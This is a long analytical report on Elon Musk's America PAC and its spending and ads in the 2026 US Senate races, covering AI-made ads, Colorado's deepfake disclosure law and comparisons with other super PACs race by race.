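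Another Pennsylvania ad, which Ecarma says was not made with AI, told viewers that if they didn't vote they might not recognise their neighbourhood. It cut from a pleasant small town to dark footage of Black men in hoodies and a protester in a keffiyeh. Ecarma calls the message racist. Like the Michigan ads, it asked for a vote without saying anything about the Republican candidate.

### AI-made images and the Colorado disclaimer

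America PAC made some of these later ads with AI. The Pennsylvania videos show looted and boarded-up shops and a child's teddy bear under piles of rubbish, with a tiny label saying they were "generated with synthetic media." The Michigan ad about running up the score uses an AI-made picture of a Black football player in a communist-themed uniform. He carries the ball towards an undefended end zone while a white player in an "America" uniform relaxes in a recliner.

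The Facebook ad that drew the most pointed criticism was about Manny Rutinel, the Democratic nominee in a competitive House race in Colorado. It showed Rutinel holding a sign calling him a "Radical," beside a scowling Senator Bernie Sanders and a Soviet hammer and sickle. America PAC stated in small print near the bottom that the image had been edited and showed speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." Ecarma presents this as an admission that the group meant to deceive voters.

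The wording of the disclosure under Rutinel's picture comes almost word for word from state law. In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly banned the distribution of political deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before a general election, if the person distributing them knows or recklessly ignores that the candidate did not do what the picture shows. The ban does not apply if the ad carries the disclosure. Any group that ran a labelled deepfake in Colorado would have to print the same sentence, so its use is evidence that America PAC was trying to comply with the law, but not of any other intention.

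The disclosure confirms that the group published a picture of Rutinel doing something he never did. It also suggests that AI was involved, since the Colorado Attorney General (2024) defines a deepfake under the law as AI-generated content. However, a cautious advertiser might add the same disclosure to a picture edited by hand. It is less certain that the ad complied with the law, which requires the disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous," because Ecarma describes it as fine print.

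Colorado's rule matters because federal law has no equivalent. In late October, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that more than 200 AI-made political ads had appeared during the cycle and that no federal regulation covered them. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, used AI against Talarico, one of America PAC's Senate targets, before America PAC did. By June it had published a video of him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) says people viewed the video millions of times.

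Ecarma argues that AI helped America PAC reach dozens of races by making ads faster and cheaper to produce. The identical Pennsylvania videos fit that explanation, but Ecarma gives no production costs, and America PAC could have afforded film crews with Musk's money. The group did not immediately respond to Ecarma's request for comment.

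## Texas: the campaign against James Talarico

America PAC put more of its early money into the Texas race than into any other. A year earlier, few people had expected Republicans would need to defend the state. Trump carried Texas by nearly 14 points in 2024, and Democrats had not won a statewide election there since 1994. But by late August 2026, Republicans feared losing the Senate seat to James Talarico.

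### Why a safe seat became close

Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, won the Republican nomination on May 26 by beating the incumbent, John Cornyn, in a runoff. Trump had endorsed Paxton a week earlier. Paxton was a risky nominee because the Republican-controlled Texas House had impeached him in 2023 over allegations of bribery and corruption, although the state Senate later acquitted him. *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the Senate Leadership Fund warned donors in spring 2025 that electing Paxton could cost $150 million to $200 million, far more than electing Cornyn.

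The primary also left Paxton short of donors. Mediaite's *Paxton’s Biggest Donors Keep Wallets Closed in Tight Senate Race* reports that national Republican groups had spent more than $100 million on Cornyn, who then turned his fundraising network towards races in other states.

The Texas Tribune reported that Talarico won his nomination in March without a runoff, so he could save money while the Republicans fought each other. By the end of June he had raised about $72 million to Paxton's $16.8 million. He raised another $64 million from July to September, a record for a Senate race, while Paxton raised $18 million, according to ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026).

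Democrats outspent Republicans on television. In August, Democrats spent $13.3 million on advertising in the race and Republicans $4.7 million, according to AdImpact data cited by Schouten and Svitek in *Musk has started spending money to help Ken Paxton*. By September 5, Talarico's campaign had spent $40.1 million on general election ads and Paxton's about $264,000. Outside groups, mainly Lone Star Liberty PAC, brought the Republican total to $24.3 million, The Texas Tribune reported. In *‘Politics is local’*, Cappelletti, Beaumont and Jalonick (2026) report a much wider gap since the May runoff, nearly $30 million to less than $3 million. Their figure for Paxton's side is lower than AdImpact's for August alone, so it probably leaves out some of the groups attacking Talarico.

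Talarico's advantage in airtime was larger than his advantage in dollars, because broadcasters give candidates a discount that super PACs don't get. Catching up is also expensive in Texas, which has 20 media markets. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, put the cost of a statewide television ad at $8 million a week. Talarico spent the summer introducing himself in positive ads, then in late August began attacking Paxton over the corruption allegations.

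Polls gave Talarico a narrow average lead in early September, and several analysts rated the race a toss-up. Even Beto O'Rourke, who lost the 2018 Texas Senate race by 2.6 percentage points, never led consistently in the polls. The national mood also helped Talarico. In a July AP-NORC poll, only 32 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the economy.

By August 30, Republicans were openly alarmed about the advertising gap, according to *Republicans fret as Talarico bombards airwaves and Paxton awaits Trump team’s cash* (Raju, Svitek and Wright, 2026). Senate Republican leaders still planned to put other states first. They wanted MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, to take the lead in Texas, according to *Trump’s PAC wades into midterms with $10 million ad buy* (Iyer, Svitek and Schouten).

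### America PAC's spending by date

Most of America PAC's first Texas spending was dated August 20, days before other Republican groups began attacking Talarico on television, The Texas Tribune reported. Those groups mostly criticised his vote against a 2025 law that bars people and entities tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from buying land in Texas.

The table lists the reported figures for America PAC's Texas spending in order. The September 4 amount comes from Schouten and Svitek, the September 11 total from WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026), and the last two totals from The Stochastic Parrot.

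| Date | Texas spending | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2 | $247,595 | First filing: mail, about half for Paxton and half against Talarico |
| September 4 | Just under $1.45 million | Second filing only, with no split between the labels |
| September 5 | $1.4 million | Digital media and printing "against Talarico" |
| September 11 | Nearly $2.4 million | Running total, both labels |
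| September 12 | $2.6 million | Running total, both labels |
| September 21 | $5.2 million | Running total, both labels |

It is unclear whether the $1.4 million reported on September 5 includes money labelled as supporting Paxton. The figure can't be the whole amount, because America PAC had by then reported $1.6 million to $1.7 million for Texas in its two filings. The Tribune may have counted only the lines labelled as opposition. If so, support for Paxton came to between $200,000 and $300,000, and the PAC spent between five and seven times as much opposing Talarico as supporting Paxton. The ratio would have been 11 to one if support had stayed at its August level.

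The other possibility is that the $1.4 million is the Texas part of the second filing, which was about the same size. It would then include any support for Paxton in that filing, and the ratio could have been much lower. America PAC's later report of October 5 gives some reason to suspect this. In it, the group listed a series of printing costs under the names of House Republicans and a $41,204 digital buy under a Democrat, Matt Dunlap of Maine. If it treated Texas the same way, some of the printing in the $1.4 million was probably for Paxton.

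America PAC's Texas total doubled in the nine days to September 21, but its later spending there is hard to separate from its spending elsewhere. The group spent $86.7 million on House and Senate general election races decided by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses FEC filings. If Texas had kept its 31 percent share from the first filing, the group would have spent about $27 million there by election day. This estimate is rough, because Texas received nearly half of the spending in the second filing and the group later spread its money over 42 races.

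These totals do not include some of the group's work in Texas, such as a Facebook ad that told Texans "your state could flip control of the Senate" and encouraged them to check their voter registration. Schouten and Svitek report that the group was also hiring for what one person who had spoken to it expected to be a large turnout operation.

Musk had business reasons to care about the result. Tesla, SpaceX and X are all headquartered in Texas, and Matt Langston, a Republican strategist in the state, told CNN that Musk's operation "does not need to have a Democrat in their backyard." Romeo, America PAC's spokesman, said the group's only priority was keeping Republicans in control of Washington. Paxton had not always been an ally. As attorney general he investigated advertisers' boycotts of X, which suited Musk, but he also ordered the release of records about Starbase, the Texas town where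 SpaceX is based, and Musk's allies fought him in court.

### How the Republican groups divided the work

According to Isenstadt, the larger rescue of Paxton's campaign began in a late August phone call, when Musk's political adviser, Chris Young, offered Senate Leadership Fund president Alex Latcham $5 million for a pro-Paxton super PAC if that group raised another $5 million. Latcham asked for $10 million instead, and proposed that the pro-Paxton group and the fund each add $5 million. Young agreed, and within days Republicans had $20 million for television ads supporting Paxton.

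Both sides soon decided that this was too little. They agreed that the Senate Leadership Fund and MAGA Inc. would pay for most of the advertising, while America PAC would concentrate on turnout. Romeo told CNN that America PAC was "working in full coordination with the entire GOP apparatus." Super PACs are allowed to plan their ads with one another, but not with a candidate or party.

| Group | Texas spending | What it bought | Main message |
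|---|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $5.2 million by September 21 | Mail, online and streaming ads | Transgender issues in its first digital ads |
| MAGA Inc. | $10 million in its first buy | Streaming television and digital ads | Taxes and the cost of living |
| Texas PAC | $181.9 million by November 9 | Mainly television ads | Included transgender issues |

MAGA Inc. disclosed its first ad buy on September 5. The two 30-second ads contrasted Paxton's proposed tax breaks with Talarico's vote against a bill requiring cities and counties to hold an election before raising their property tax revenue by more than 3.5 percent. The narrator said: "Talarico? Higher taxes. Paxton? Lower taxes." Talarico's own plan would raise taxes on corporations and billionaires and expand tax credits for parents and lower-income workers.

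MAGA Inc. labelled half of the $10 million as support for Paxton and half as opposition to Talarico. Both ads covered both men, so the even split probably comes from dividing the cost of each ad rather than running separate positive and negative campaigns. America PAC reported the same even split for its Texas mail in August.

MAGA Inc. ran its television ads on streaming services rather than broadcast channels, and America PAC also used streaming, but their messages differed. MAGA Inc. gave viewers a reason to choose Paxton, while America PAC's best-known Texas ads attacked Talarico over gender. Talarico was spending heavily to remind voters of Paxton's scandals, so attacking Talarico had the added advantage of not requiring anyone to defend Paxton. Even Trump struggled to promote Paxton. *Trump's first major midterm money move* (Boak, 2026) reports that the president said that week, "You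 might not like the way he looks, you might not love his look," before calling Paxton perhaps the best attorney general in the country.

The Senate Leadership Fund's new group, Texas PAC, then became much larger than either of them. It reserved about $51.3 million of television time, and one of its first ads attacked Talarico with the slogan "For They/Them, Not You," according to KLIF's *$51.3M GOP Push Backs Paxton, Hits Talarico* (2026).

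MAGA Inc. did not spend on that scale in Texas under its own name. PaidForPolitics counts $41.3 million of its independent spending across 65 decided races, and Texas accounted for only part of that. MAGA Inc.'s post-election report shows that it paid out $471.2 million in 2026 and had $3.5 million left on November 23. Much of the money must have gone out in other ways, such as transfers to other groups, which may have spent some of it in Texas.

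### Talarico's response and the result

Talarico had built his campaign partly on criticism of wealthy donors, and the involvement of Elon Musk, the world's richest man, fitted that message. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, responded to MAGA Inc.'s ads by saying that "billionaire-backed dark money groups" were lying because they feared a "people-powered movement," and that Talarico had voted for the largest property tax cut in Texas history. Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting Talarico, also had money from a billionaire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and had raised nearly $22 million in total by mid-July, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

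National Democrats used Musk's name more directly. The day after America PAC's first disclosures, the party's House campaign committee issued a news release singling out Republicans who were benefiting from his money. Democratic strategists hoped to repeat the 2025 Wisconsin race, in which they made Musk an issue and the candidate he backed lost by 10 points. It is unclear whether Talarico's campaign sent fundraising appeals naming Musk. Talarico's record $64 million quarter doesn't show that it did, because the quarter began two months before America PAC disclosed any spending and he had already raised more than $30 million in the previous one.

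Campaigns and groups on both sides spent more than $112 million on ads in the Texas race between September 8 and 27, over a fifth of the total for all Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026). Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Thune, Senate GOP rain cash on Texas to boost Ken Paxton* that Republicans spent $122 million to help Paxton over all of September, but the polls had hardly moved.

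Talarico won on November 3. He became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) reported that night that he had 60 percent of the vote, but this was probably a partial count.

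Outside groups spent $416.9 million on the general election, including $109.3 million on Talarico's side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Texas Senate 2026* (2026). The remaining $308 million or so, nearly three times as much, was on Paxton's side. With the money each candidate had raised by the end of September included, the totals were roughly $342 million for Paxton and $245 million for Talarico, although some of the candidates' money went to their primaries. Texas PAC alone spent $181.9 million, within the range that the Senate Leadership Fund had predicted in 2025 for a Paxton campaign.

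The result alone cannot show how the spending affected the race. Republicans spent so much in Texas because Paxton was already losing, so heavy spending would have coincided with a Republican defeat even if every ad had worked as intended. Steady polls could mean that the ads had little effect, or that they stopped Talarico from pulling further ahead while he was spending record sums of his own. America PAC's effect is even harder to isolate because its mail and digital ads reached voters during the same weeks as a far larger television campaign.

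The result also has good explanations that have nothing to do with Musk. Radcliffe credits Talarico's appeal to churchgoers and to moderate Republicans uneasy about Paxton, along with years of growth in the suburbs of Dallas, Houston and Austin. Trump's unpopularity hurt Republicans in many other states. Musk's money may have helped Republicans most outside Texas. Isenstadt reports that his gifts let them spend more on unexpectedly close races in Kansas and South Carolina.

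## Ohio, Iowa and Alaska: attacks in three seats held by Republicans

America PAC attacked Democrats in Ohio, Iowa and Alaska on much the same schedule as in Texas, but with far less money. Democrats won all three Senate seats from Republicans, although Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points and Alaska by 13.1 in 2024.

America PAC began with mail in the second half of August and added online and streaming ads by September 9. News From The States reported that the group's first filing listed $105,675 for Ohio, $54,600 for Iowa and $17,235 for Alaska. Martinez describes the Ohio money as support for Republican Jon Husted, but the figure may combine support and opposition, as the same article's Texas figure did.

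The September ads were almost all attacks, and even a small amount of such spending could shift the group's balance toward opposition in these states. Legum and colleagues put the cost of its transgender ads in five states at about $1 million by September 21, with more than half spent in Texas. That leaves less than $500,000 for Ohio, Iowa, Alaska and Michigan together. The group's August mail in those four states cost about $203,000. If it divided the mail evenly between support and opposition and bought no more in September, its ratio of opposition to support spending there could have been as high as six to one. Any later mail divided the same way would have lowered that ratio.

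The table compares America PAC with Americans for Prosperity Action (AFP Action), the super PAC of the conservative network backed by the industrialist Charles Koch, and Senate Majority PAC, the Democrats' main Senate super PAC. AFP Action's totals come from its Schedule E filings of August 20 and 21. The Washington Examiner reported AFP Action's digital campaign in *Koch-affiliated AFP Action launches seven-figure midterm ad campaign targeting five Senate races*, and the Democratic ad reservations come from Axios' *Scoop*.

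| State | America PAC, first filing | AFP Action, total by August 20–21 | AFP Action, digital campaign | Senate Majority PAC, television reservations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $105,675 | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $60 million |
| Iowa | $54,600 | $2.9 million | $750,000 | $30.5 million |
| Alaska | $17,235 | $393,000 | $700,000 | $11 million |

America PAC's later spending in each state can be roughly estimated by assuming that the three states kept their shares of the first filing. On that basis, the group's $86.7 million in decided races would have included about $11.4 million for Ohio, $5.9 million for Iowa and $1.9 million for Alaska. These figures are probably too high, because the group later spread its money across many House races. Even so, they would make America PAC a minor spender. In Iowa and Alaska, they are about 15 percent of the combined spending by America PAC,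 AFP Action and Senate Majority PAC, using the table's figures for the latter two, and other groups also spent money there.

### Ohio: Sherrod Brown against Jon Husted

Ohio held a special election for the last two years of JD Vance's Senate term. Governor Mike DeWine had appointed Jon Husted to the seat in January 2025, when Vance became vice president. Sherrod Brown had served three terms in Ohio's other seat before losing it to Bernie Moreno in 2024. *Sherrod Brown comfortably outraises Jon Husted* (Sivaraman, 2026) reported that Brown raised $14.1 million in direct donations from April to June 2026, more than twice as much as Husted.

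The Senate Leadership Fund was among the other groups that attacked Brown. It ran a six-figure campaign around an Ohio State football game, with mobile billboards and planes towing banners that read "OH-NO to Sherrod Brown," according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Republican super PAC to target Sherrod Brown during Ohio State-Texas game* (2026). Like America PAC, the fund also ran ads on transgender issues.

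AFP Action endorsed Husted in March, and in May it bought $750,000 of streaming, YouTube and Meta ads praising his part in passing a large tax cut (Downs, 2026, *AFP Action Continues Support for Husted*). In August it released one ad about Husted "Putting Ohio First" and another about Brown's "48 Years" as a career politician. *Grassroots Support for Jon Husted Continues* (Downs, 2026) says one of the ads describes Brown as "fired" in 2024, the same word America PAC's narrator used a month later.

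By October 19, a new group called Enough Promises Ohio had reported spending more than $1.58 million to promote Greg Levy, a socialist Senate candidate, and to oppose Brown. *GOP-linked super PAC spends $1.58 million boosting socialist, attacking Sherrod Brown* (2026) traced the money to Republican consultants with ties to Trump and Moreno. Levy disavowed the group's mail and accused its organisers of impersonating him. The group presumably wanted to draw left-wing votes away from Brown. If so, its spending in support of Levy was meant to help the Republican, and the support label can mislead in any race with a third candidate.

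Brown won the Ohio race, which CNN projected with 88 percent of the vote counted and Brown ahead by 48.5 percent to 46.6 (Stevenson 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*). David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, had told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias 2026) credits Brown's focus on affordability. The race was close enough that either factor, or any of many smaller ones, could have been decisive.

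### Crypto money and the data centre backlash

The crypto industry probably spent far more against Brown than America PAC did. Fairshake, a super PAC whose backers include the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in late September that it would spend $30 million on the race. By October 27 the total had passed $55 million, according to *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026). That is nearly two-thirds of what America PAC spent on its 42 decided races combined.

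Davis-Diver, writing in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, describes the spending as revenge on Senate Democrats, who had voted down a bill the industry wanted, despite threats from its political groups. Brown was out of office at the time of the vote. But Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take the Senate, and Ohio was one of their best chances, so defeating him would have punished the whole party.

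The industry also had reason to fear Brown himself, because he is a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and would probably have had a lot of influence over crypto regulation if he returned to the Senate. Fairshake had spent $40 million in his 2024 race and took credit for his defeat.

Musk's America PAC attacked Brown as one way to help Republicans control Congress. For the crypto group Fairshake, keeping Brown out of the Senate was a goal in itself, and Husted mattered mainly because he would hold the seat instead.

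Crypto companies had given $189 million to political groups for the 2026 elections, including $82.6 million to Fairshake and $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). Public Citizen is a consumer group that campaigns against corporate money in politics.

Brown made this spending a campaign issue and tied it to local concern about data centres. At an event in Toledo, he told supporters that the "crypto/data center crowd" was spending against him because he would take them on. Meta was building a data centre on a 280-acre site about 20 miles away, over residents' objections. Brown also linked data centres to household bills, saying, "Your electric rates go up and you have no say in it."

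Brown grouped crypto firms with data centre builders, although they are different companies with different interests. This suited a campaign about affordability, because even voters who have no opinion on digital asset regulation pay electricity bills. Each new crypto ad then gave him another chance to talk about prices.

The technology money might have hurt Husted more than it helped, as Davis-Diver suggests, but Brown's win is weak evidence of that. Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 and Brown lost, then it spent more than $55 million in 2026 and he won. The biggest change between those elections was in Trump's standing, which would have helped Brown whether or not voters cared who paid for the ads.

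The Ohio loss was unusual for the industry. According to PaidForPolitics, Defend American Jobs, the arm of the Fairshake network that backs Republicans, spent $72.5 million in decided general election races, of which $56.6 million went to the losing side. If the money against Brown passed through that group, Ohio accounts for nearly all of that $56.6 million.

### How Brown used Musk to raise money

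Musk kept a low profile in 2026, as Lim (2026) observes in *Elon Musk goes big on 2026 elections, but not from center stage*, but Brown tried to draw attention to him. On September 18, nine days after Axios reported on America PAC's new ads, Brown (2026) wrote on Substack that "Big Tech billionaires like Elon Musk" were trying to win by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on ads, and that in Ohio "we put workers over billionaires."

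A longer appeal, *Elon Musk, $39.63, and the ALCS* (Brown, 2026), followed on October 16. It compared the $276 million that Musk had given to Republican groups with the Brown campaign's average grassroots donation of $39.63. Brown calculated that Musk's total was 6,964,421 times larger. He also said that nearly 200,000 people had donated between July and September, 58,260 of them for the first time. The appeal included a donation button below a paragraph about going to a baseball game.

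The sum is correct, but most of the $276 million had little to do with Ohio. At least $168 million went towards helping Paxton in Texas. The appeal's footer also puts Republican spending in Ohio at $270 million, which is so close to Musk's figure that a hurried reader could easily confuse the two. If the Ohio figure is right, America PAC accounted for about 4 percent of it, using the generous estimate of $11.4 million.

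Brown's campaign seems to have been measuring how well Musk's name raised money. The donation links in the October appeal carry a tracking code that includes the word "musk", which would let staff separate the money raised by that message from other donations. The campaign has not published the results. Musk's involvement in America PAC gave Democrats a reason to donate, a problem AFP Action mostly avoided because few voters have strong feelings about it.

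### Iowa: Josh Turek against Ashley Hinson

Iowa's seat was open because the Republican incumbent, Joni Ernst, was retiring. Hinson, a member of the US House, faced Turek, a state representative. America PAC spent $54,600 on mail in August, about half of what it spent in Ohio, and its September ads attacked Turek on gender. His campaign addressed the claims directly and said he opposes surgery for minors.

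AFP Action had been in the race much longer, and by August 21 it had spent $2.9 million there, more than 50 times the amount in America PAC's first filing. The Washington Examiner described AFP Action's later digital campaign, which included $750,000 for Iowa, as a way of boosting Republican candidates. That was its purpose, but AFP Action was also paying for material about Democrats.

In its August 21 filing, AFP Action listed $26,866.50 of media production under Hinson and the same amount under Turek. It did the same for the two candidates in New Hampshire. Like America PAC, it apparently split single bills between two candidates.

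AFP Action also corrected an earlier entry by moving $175,000 of media placement, first reported on August 6, from Hinson to Turek. The ads had already been bought, so the correction changed only the reported figures. If the group counted the Hinson money as support and the Turek money as opposition, its oppose-to-support ratio would differ depending on whether it was calculated before or after August 21.

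AFP Action and America PAC handled mail and digital ads in nearly opposite ways. In the same filing, AFP Action listed a $62,804.01 Iowa mailer under Hinson alone and an Alaska mailer under Dan Sullivan alone, but split media costs between the two parties' candidates. America PAC split its mail costs evenly, at least in Texas, and its later digital ads were mostly about the Democrat.

Other Republican groups also ran attack ads, but America PAC chose to leave the Republican candidates out of its attacks. AFP Action made both positive ads and attack ads for the same races, and MAGA Inc. put both candidates into each of its first Texas ads. Both groups faced the same electorate as America PAC in the same year. The most likely explanation for the difference is the audience. AFP Action's May ads in Ohio were meant to reach about 1.7 million people, many of whom would have needed reasons to like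 Husted. America PAC wanted to reach Republicans who already preferred their party's candidate but might not vote.

America PAC's late start may also have led it to choose attacks. It began in the second half of August, when early voting was only weeks away in some states, while a group that starts in March can spend months building up a candidate before turning to the opponent. An attack that voters had already heard in 2024 was also quick to produce.

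Polls before election night showed Turek and Hinson nearly tied. Turek won, and he led 50.8 percent to 46.1 in the count reported that night in *Josh Turek defeats Ashley Hinson in Iowa Senate race* (Skinner and Commander, 2026). *Josh Turek flips control of Senate with Iowa upset* (Clayworth, 2026) reported that he was the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Iowa since 2008 and that his victory secured the party's majority. Iowa was the deciding seat only because of the order in which the races were called. Democrats finished with 56 seats, counting two senators who caucus with them, so they would have controlled the Senate even if they had lost Ohio, Iowa and Alaska.

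### Alaska: Mary Peltola against Dan Sullivan

America PAC spent less in Alaska than in Ohio or Iowa. Its August mail there cost only $17,235. If the group had divided that evenly between attacking Peltola and supporting her opponent, another $17,235 of attack-only ads would have been enough to bring the state's ratio of attack to support spending to three to one. The group attacked Peltola first on gender and later over her supposed ties to billionaires.

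The gender attack had little to do with the rest of the campaign. Peltola campaigned on the cost of living, which is especially high in the state's remote villages. In the last televised debate, on October 15, she complained that "everything costs too much" and described village households that paid $1,500 a month for electricity. Sullivan, a two-term senator, talked about oil, gas and a long-promised pipeline (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Peltola's campaign, like the others, disputed America PAC's September claims.

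AFP Action planned to spend $700,000 on digital ads in Alaska. Its total for the state was about $393,000 on August 21, so at least $307,000 of that campaign must have come later.

Alaska's voting system complicates the choice between attacking one candidate and supporting another. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate with more than half of the first choices wins. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate in last place, move each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat until two candidates remain.

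Ranked-choice voting usually makes attacks riskier, because a candidate may need second choices from a rival's supporters, who are unlikely to give them to someone who has attacked their favourite. But Sullivan did not need second choices from Peltola's supporters. Peltola was the only Democrat on the ballot and was sure to be one of the last two candidates, so officials would never have transferred her ballots to anyone else.

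The need for second-choice votes gave America PAC no reason to avoid attacking Peltola in Alaska. The second choices that could have helped Senator Sullivan belonged to voters who chose Gerald Heikes, another Republican, or Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., who had no party listed. An attack on Peltola would not offend either group and might persuade some of them not to rank her.

An attack-only ad in Alaska doesn't show voters how to rank the other candidates. If a Heikes voter dislikes Peltola but ranks nobody else, that ballot drops out of the count when officials eliminate Heikes. A mailer asking that voter to rank the senator second would be more useful than another warning about Peltola. Positive mail is even more useful because there are two Dan Sullivans, and attacking Peltola doesn't help voters find the right one.

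Those second choices could have mattered, because Peltola was only 354 votes above half. Sondagio's *Alaska Senate race 2026 result* (2026) gives her 144,302 of the 287,896 votes, or 50.1 percent, and Sullivan 131,844, as of November 18. If Sullivan had received another 708 votes and nothing else had changed, Peltola would have had no majority, and the count would have gone to further rounds.

Winning those rounds would have been much harder for him. Sullivan trailed by 12,458 votes, and the other candidates and write-ins had 11,750 between them. Even if all of those ballots had gone to him, he would have been 708 votes short. If, more realistically, 60 percent of them had ranked him next, 15 percent had ranked Peltola and the rest had ranked neither, he would have gained about 5,300 votes on her. He would then have needed roughly 7,200 additional supporters at the polls, compared with 12,458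 in an ordinary election. Ranked-choice voting therefore made a turnout campaign for Sullivan more promising, provided that someone also told Republicans to rank him.

The Associated Press called the race on November 17, two weeks after election day. Peltola is the first Alaska Native elected to the Senate and, like Turek in Iowa, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in her state since 2008.

### Where America PAC treated the three races differently

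America PAC used nearly the same plan in all three states, sending mail in August and then running attacks about gender online and on streaming services. The Ohio ad did draw on Brown's history, reminding Republicans that they had already beaten him once. Turek, who was new to statewide politics, faced no equivalent attack. Peltola had lost her House seat in 2024, but the bathroom claim was unrelated to that defeat.

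AFP Action's more balanced approach did no better. PaidForPolitics counts money as successful if it supported a winner or opposed a loser. By that measure, about 1 percent of America PAC's money succeeded ($640,000 of $86.7 million), as did about 2 percent of AFP Action's ($1.8 million of $91.4 million). Both groups put most of their money behind Republicans in competitive races in a very good year for Democrats, so their nearly identical records reflect the year more than whether voters prefer praise or criticism.

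The states differ most clearly in how much America PAC spent per voter. Ohio received six times as much August mail money as Alaska but has many more people. About 4.1 million Ohioans and 1.2 million Iowans voted in the 2022 Senate elections. At that turnout, the spending in America PAC's first filing comes to under 3 cents per voter in Ohio and between 4 and 5 cents in Iowa, compared with 6 cents per vote cast in Alaska in 2026.

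AFP Action favoured Alaska much more heavily than America PAC did. Its digital campaign spent about 36 cents per voter in Ohio and $2.43 in Alaska, nearly seven times as much. America PAC's mail spending per voter was only a little over twice as high in Alaska as in Ohio. A group that wanted to change the outcome by turning out a few thousand Republicans who would otherwise not vote had good reason to favour Alaska even more than AFP Action did. America PAC instead put most of its early money into larger states, where the same number of extra voters would have been a much smaller share of the total.

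## Maine, New Hampshire and Michigan: registration ads and mail

America PAC's August registration ads in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire were its first significant ad spending since Wisconsin's 2025 court race, according to an NBC News report quoted by Political Wire. Mail about the Senate candidates followed later that month, and Republicans lost the Senate races in all three states.

The table shows how differently the group treated the three states. The mail totals come from *Elon Musk wades into Maine's Senate race* (Davis, 2026), and the Maine total comes from The Standard. The cost per vote uses November's turnout for Maine and New Hampshire and the 2022 midterm turnout for Michigan.

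| State | August mail | Mail cost per vote | Reported aim of the mail | Online attacks on the Senate Democrat by September 22 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | $170,224 | 24 cents | Support for Susan Collins | No | Troy Jackson (D) won, 52.8% to 47.1% |
| New Hampshire | $91,458.50 | 14 cents | Opposition to Chris Pappas | No | Pappas (D) won, 55.9% to 42.1% |
| Michigan | $25,605 | Under 1 cent | Not reported | Yes | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |

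America PAC spent about four times as much per vote on mail in Maine as in Alaska, so it concentrated some of its early spending where a few thousand extra voters would matter most.

### How the registration ads worked

Turnout campaigns work from the state's voter file, which leaves out unregistered people. Registration drives therefore usually start with a commercial database of adults and remove everyone already in the voter file. They then use a statistical model to guess which of the remaining people lean towards their party, based on details such as age, neighbourhood and the politics of others in the household.

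The campaign then uploads the list, as it would for a turnout ad. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, matches the people on it to accounts using scrambled codes made from their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Some of America PAC's ads only reminded viewers that their state's Senate race could decide control of the chamber. On television, that message would encourage Democrats to register as much as Republicans, but showing it only to likely Republicans helps their party without mentioning either one. Judging by the group's purpose, its lists were almost certainly mostly of Republicans, though Meta does not publish the names on an advertiser's list.

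The support and oppose totals probably exclude these ads, because an ad that only asks people to register is not an independent expenditure, even if it mentions a candidate. America PAC's first filing is consistent with this, since it listed only printing although the group had been advertising online that month. The three-to-one ratio therefore seems to omit the group's first digital ads, and their cost would have appeared in its regular reports as an ordinary expense.

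All three states let people register on election day, so those who saw the ads in August faced no imminent deadline. Early registration still helps a campaign because it adds people to the voter file in time for mail, a canvasser's visit and reminders about early voting.

Registration work can also supply a group with data. Fortune (2024) reported in August that state officials were looking into America PAC's website, where links to registration information had stopped working. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2024), the group's lawyers told the office of Michigan's secretary of state that America PAC was using the data it collected "to register voters and encourage them to vote." It is unclear whether the 2026 ads also collected personal details.

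Registration mail caused trouble again in 2026. Moore reports that state election officials warned about misleading mailers from Ready to Register, the voter registration group with ties to America PAC.

### Maine: mail in support of Susan Collins

Susan Collins, a Republican first elected in 1996, was seeking a sixth term in a state that Trump lost by about 7 points in 2024. Democrats had unusual difficulty choosing her opponent. Graham Platner, a progressive harbour master, won the June primary after Governor Janet Mills suspended her campaign on April 30. He had stayed in the race after the discovery that he had a tattoo resembling a Nazi SS symbol. He apologised for the tattoo and said he had not known its meaning. Stanton (2026), in *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*, describes the campaign as tumultuous for the party.

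Maine Democrats replaced Platner as their nominee at a convention in Bangor on July 25, where 566 of the 571 delegates who voted chose Troy Jackson, a former president of the Maine Senate, according to Michigan Public's *Democrats in Maine formally nominate Troy Jackson* (2026).

America PAC's mail went out about a month later. Its Maine total was second only to its Texas total. The Standard describes all of the Maine money as going towards Collins's campaign, but some of it may have been labelled as opposing Jackson.

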